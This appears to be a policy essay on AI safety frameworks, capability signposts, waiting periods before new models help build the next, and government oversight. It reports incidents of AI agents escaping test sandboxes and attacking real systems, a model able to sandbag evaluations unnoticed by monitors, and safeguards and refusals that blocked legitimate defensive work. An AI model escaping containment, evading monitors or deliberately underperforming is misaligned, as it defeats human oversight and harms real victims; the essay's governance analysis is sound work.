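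The new version of Google DeepMind's safety framework adds lower thresholds for some dangers, including one for models that could hide their actions well enough to undermine human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, welcomes this earlier threshold but calls its definition vague, because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The threshold gives no warning time if evaluators can't tell whether a model has reached it.

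OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cyber, and self-improvement. The High level can serve as a warning before Critical, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cyber before it tested Astra. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 version did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI had more than a year to prepare before the Astra result, and the security work that followed suggests that much of the response was not ready.

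Governments have based laws on frameworks like these. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* names California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as examples. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but its own framework remains the foundation.

Meeting the legal requirements does not guarantee that protection will be ready in time. METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks, based mainly on the EU code and partly on the California law, but warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

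GovAI also describes a change in how Anthropic treats a late response. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before models reached the next danger level, so a delay in $R$ would have delayed the models too. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following all the recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful company paused, less careful ones could set the pace. Without an automatic pause, the warning time has to be long enough for the protections to be ready.

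### A wait before new models help build the next

Another way to gain time is to delay the use of new models in AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes this as part of an outline for US legislation. He suggests that for the first 60 to 90 days, developers should not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

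Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may extend it. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

In the worked example, one test and the response to it take about 76 days. A 90-day wait would cover both, but a 60-day wait would end about two weeks too soon. A 14-day wait would be long enough for a quick METR-style test but would leave no time to build protection if the result was bad. Anthropic could still voluntarily extend the wait after a bad result.

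The wait would delay research by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model's horizon is about 1.5 times as long as that of a model trained 60 days earlier, and only about 1.1 times as long as that of one trained 14 days earlier.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much a waiting period for new AI models would delay superintelligence. In the forecasts, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each successive AI model.

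The AI Futures Project's own estimates are similar. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calculates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that the figures are very uncertain. The two sets of estimates are also not independent, because they come from the same forecasting model.

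In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing progress so that risk prevention could keep up, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait would not provide that much time. The wait could still be valuable because it would guarantee time for testing, especially since Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.

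How often the rule applies depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable. If it covered only models with at least twice the horizon of their immediate predecessor, a company that improved its models 1.6-fold at a time would never have to wait, even though two such steps would multiply the horizon by 2.6. Annawang proposes closing this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. In the estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the rule would apply to every small improvement.

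Lifland supports a longer wait and would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland also argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

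The proposed wait applies to AI research, so it would give less protection against cyber attacks. A company could still sell a new model to the public during the 60 to 90 days, unless another rule stopped it. The wait also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents in a safety test.

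## Which signposts should trigger action, and by whom?

Frequent tests help only if people have agreed beforehand which results call for action. The table lists five signposts for a dangerous task, such as a network attack, in their expected order.

| Signpost | What it shows | Likely false alarms | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent completes every stage separately | It has the skills but may not be able to combine them | Each test starts from a clean state | Developer pays for many full runs and starts building protection |
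| First complete run, in any number of attempts | The whole task is possible | Leaked answers, or a shortcut in the test | Developer limits release and tells the government privately |
| Success at a stated rate, such as 50% | A user could rely on the agent | Too few runs, or an undefended target | Outsiders repeat the test; developer pauses work that lacks protection |
| Success at a cost an attacker could afford | Criminals have a reason to use it | The cost leaves out setup or the risk of getting caught | Government warns likely targets; developer vets users and withholds the weights |
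| Autonomous acts outside a test | An agent will use the ability unasked | A tester left a connection open by mistake | Developer stops related runs at once and reports the incident |

Developers have to act first because they have the model before anyone else does. Governments need to do what a developer can't or won't, such as warn likely victims, order an independent test, or stop a company that ignores a bad result.

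### Turning signposts into rules

The rule "completes every stage" should specify a success rate. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps. If the rule requires 90% success at each step, it triggers action when the chance of a complete run is about 3%. If it requires 98%, it doesn't trigger until that chance is 52%. The 90% threshold is better here, because the response is extra test runs, which take little effort.

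A stated success rate needs a margin of error. Three successes in ten runs, the first result for Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Six in ten are compatible with 26% to 88%. A sensible rule would start easy measures when the top of the range passes the threshold and demanding ones when the bottom does. For a threshold of 50%, three in ten would justify the easy measures, and even after six in ten, more runs would be needed before the demanding ones.

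An attacker's average cost per success is the price of a run divided by the success rate. The Last Ones takes a person 20 hours, so an expert who charged $50 an hour would cost $1,000. At $85 a run, an agent is cheaper once it succeeds more than 8.5% of the time. An attacker who can fail safely may find an agent affordable long before its success rate reaches 50%, so the order in the table is only a guide.

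Autonomous acts also departed from the expected order in 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems in January, about three months before any model completed The Last Ones, because testers had accidentally left it a connection. Meta disclosed a similar accident in the summer. Such accidents are weak evidence that a model would try to escape, but the developer should still stop the run because they harm real victims.

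### What forecasters should publish

Forecasters can't restrict a model, but others use their estimates to plan. A useful forecast specifies the signpost, the conditions and the date, for example a 70% chance that some model will complete a given range at least once in 50 runs by the end of June. Anyone can check that forecast later, and a government can decide now what it would do if the event happened.

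Forecasts also need to allow for sudden jumps in capability. Suppose the best model completes a task 1% of the time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, Ord's half-life model predicts that a successor released two and a half months later would succeed about 6% of the time. But Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of its trend. At the current pace, seven months of progress nearly quadruples the horizon, and a fourfold gain would raise the success rate from 1% to 32%.

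If each release has a 10% chance of such a gain, the average forecast for the next model rises only from 6% to 8%, but the chance of at least one such gain over four releases is 34%. A forecaster who publishes only the average leaves out the chance of a large gain, which is the possibility that most needs preparation.

Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers who have time for only one indicator to follow METR's time horizons, and to watch the slope more than the latest point. That advice was reasonable when Opus 4.6 was the leading model, but the slope is also hard to read if the newest points are unreliable. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* suggests watching benchmarks of AI research skills and signs of automation inside companies as well.

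Signs inside companies can appear earlier than benchmark scores, which improve only after the research behind a new model is finished. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) recommended that the company publish more of these leading indicators. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

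### Three decisions on early evidence

OpenAI restricted its Astra model on 7 August, when it knew only that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability. It paused some work, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and said that government agencies would test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

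OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company then checked for a false alarm. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

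OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for that result before changing its controls, people inside the company could have kept using the model under the old ones for another 25 days. The delay was also short. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August and released Astra broadly on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

It is less clear that 27 days were enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol, but it still did not refuse about one attempt in twelve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this unprompted, but signposts based on test scores are less dependable for a model with this ability.

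In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, something it had never done for a model it wasn't selling. Willison found the risks credible and thought the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

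OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the restriction, but on 30 April OpenAI announced that it would offer GPT-5.5 Cyber only to approved defenders (AI Law Wiki, 2026). One company's restriction lasts only until another company catches up. In this case that took at most 100 days, the time until Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.

The third decision was Anthropic's statement, in a securities filing of 10 November, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this statement on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with two earlier versions. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened.

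On 9 November, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy also counts expected progress, which outsiders can't easily check. Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts.

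Meeting the threshold also has no automatic consequence. At that point, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work, have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models, and pursue ambitious security research. GovAI notes that the company does not treat the goals in its safety roadmap as hard commitments. On 10 November, Anthropic had met the threshold and was still working out the implications.

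By the end of the month, Anthropic had taken some costly steps. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

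Lifland estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If the postponement is that short, the delay's main value would be better security for that one model.

### Is there a fire alarm?

In 2017, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that signs of danger don't by themselves create agreement to act. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it.

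Yudkowsky's explanation is that people look around to see whether others are worried, and everyone else looks calm because they are doing the same. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm sounds, everyone knows at once that it is acceptable to leave. He expected no equivalent for advanced AI. However impressive the next result, respected people could still say that the danger was far away, and anyone who reacted would risk looking foolish.

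The decisions on Astra and Mythos Preview count against a strong version of this argument. Both companies restricted a model before it had done any known harm, without waiting for the rest of the industry to agree. A written threshold probably helped OpenAI, because "cannot rule out" was already an acceptable reason to act. But staff let the test continue after the alert about OpenAI's agents on 27 June, and OpenAI introduced its rule about pausing within 30 minutes only after the breach.

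Agreement between organisations has been much harder to reach, as Yudkowsky predicted. Amodei opposes a pause, but Lifland wants one as soon as possible. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. These people have seen much of the same public evidence.

Competition makes this worse. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive defended dropping the company's pledge to pause, saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

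Even real incidents produced only temporary pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in July. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. But *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping altogether.

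### What false alarms cost

If dangerous models are rare, even a good test will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one new model in 20 is dangerous, and a signpost flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so only about a third of the alarms would be real. If every alarm led to a month's pause, developers would spend about two months pausing harmless models for each month pausing a dangerous one, and they would soon press for a weaker rule.

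Some false alarms are still worth their cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real, $C$ the cost of the response and $L$ the loss it would prevent. Acting is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A response that would prevent a loss 50 times as large as the one it causes is justified if the prevented loss has a 2% chance of happening, but the chance must be 50% if that loss is only twice as large. This is why the table starts with extra tests and private notice and leaves pauses for later. It also helps explain the disagreement over pausing, since people who expect a much larger loss should act on weaker evidence.

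An alarm that leads to blunt safeguards can hinder people outside the company and weaken defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security. In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, Bailey (2026) makes a similar complaint about the July attack, which Hugging Face had to study with a Chinese model because American ones refused.

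Early warnings also invite suspicion about motives. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's statements about risk have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules to benefit one's own company). The suspicion has some basis, because monitoring and audits have fixed costs that a large developer can absorb more easily than a small one, and limited releases give well-connected partners the newest model first.

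Rules can reduce this advantage by basing obligations on what a model can do. Ten runs of The Last Ones at $85 each cost $850, so testing for that signpost need not exclude small developers. Protection after a bad result would cost far more. A small company's model that can take over a network is as dangerous as a large company's, so exempting it would defeat the purpose of the rule, although Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller companies unnecessary burdens.

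### Who can check, and who can stop a model

In the United States, outside auditing was still largely voluntary in early December 2026. METR, for example, examined Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Anthropic could redact private information from the results. Even so, outside review can catch plain mistakes. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

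Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, advocated similar steps across the industry.

Incident reporting has larger gaps. According to Bailey, the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered a report under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, counts a loss of control as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. A rule like that can't provide early warning, because the precursors that matter most harm nobody. A better rule would require a confidential report whenever an agent gets out of a test environment, even if it does no damage. A government would then have learned of OpenAI's May incidents about six weeks before the breach.

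Some companies now support stronger duties. Amodei wants the law to require public disclosure of serious incidents, and OpenAI argues that developers should have to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself. Amodei also says the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

The US government can already restrict access to a model in some circumstances. Announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show that Claude Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the government approved this and export controls were lifted. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are a poor tool for preventing accidents during training or testing, and they would not have stopped OpenAI's test in July.

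Amodei therefore proposes that the government should be able to block the commercial release, training or internal use of frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power, arguing that companies are worse placed than the government to weigh the risks of their own work fairly. The science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputed judgements, but clear signposts would narrow the disputes because the parties could agree in advance which result justifies which restriction.

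States have led regulation so far, and Congress may override their laws. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and both think companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. Anthropic argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws requiring developers to describe their safety practices are no longer enough. A government can learn from a published safety plan what a company intends to do at a signpost, but the plan gives it no power to act if the company doesn't follow through.
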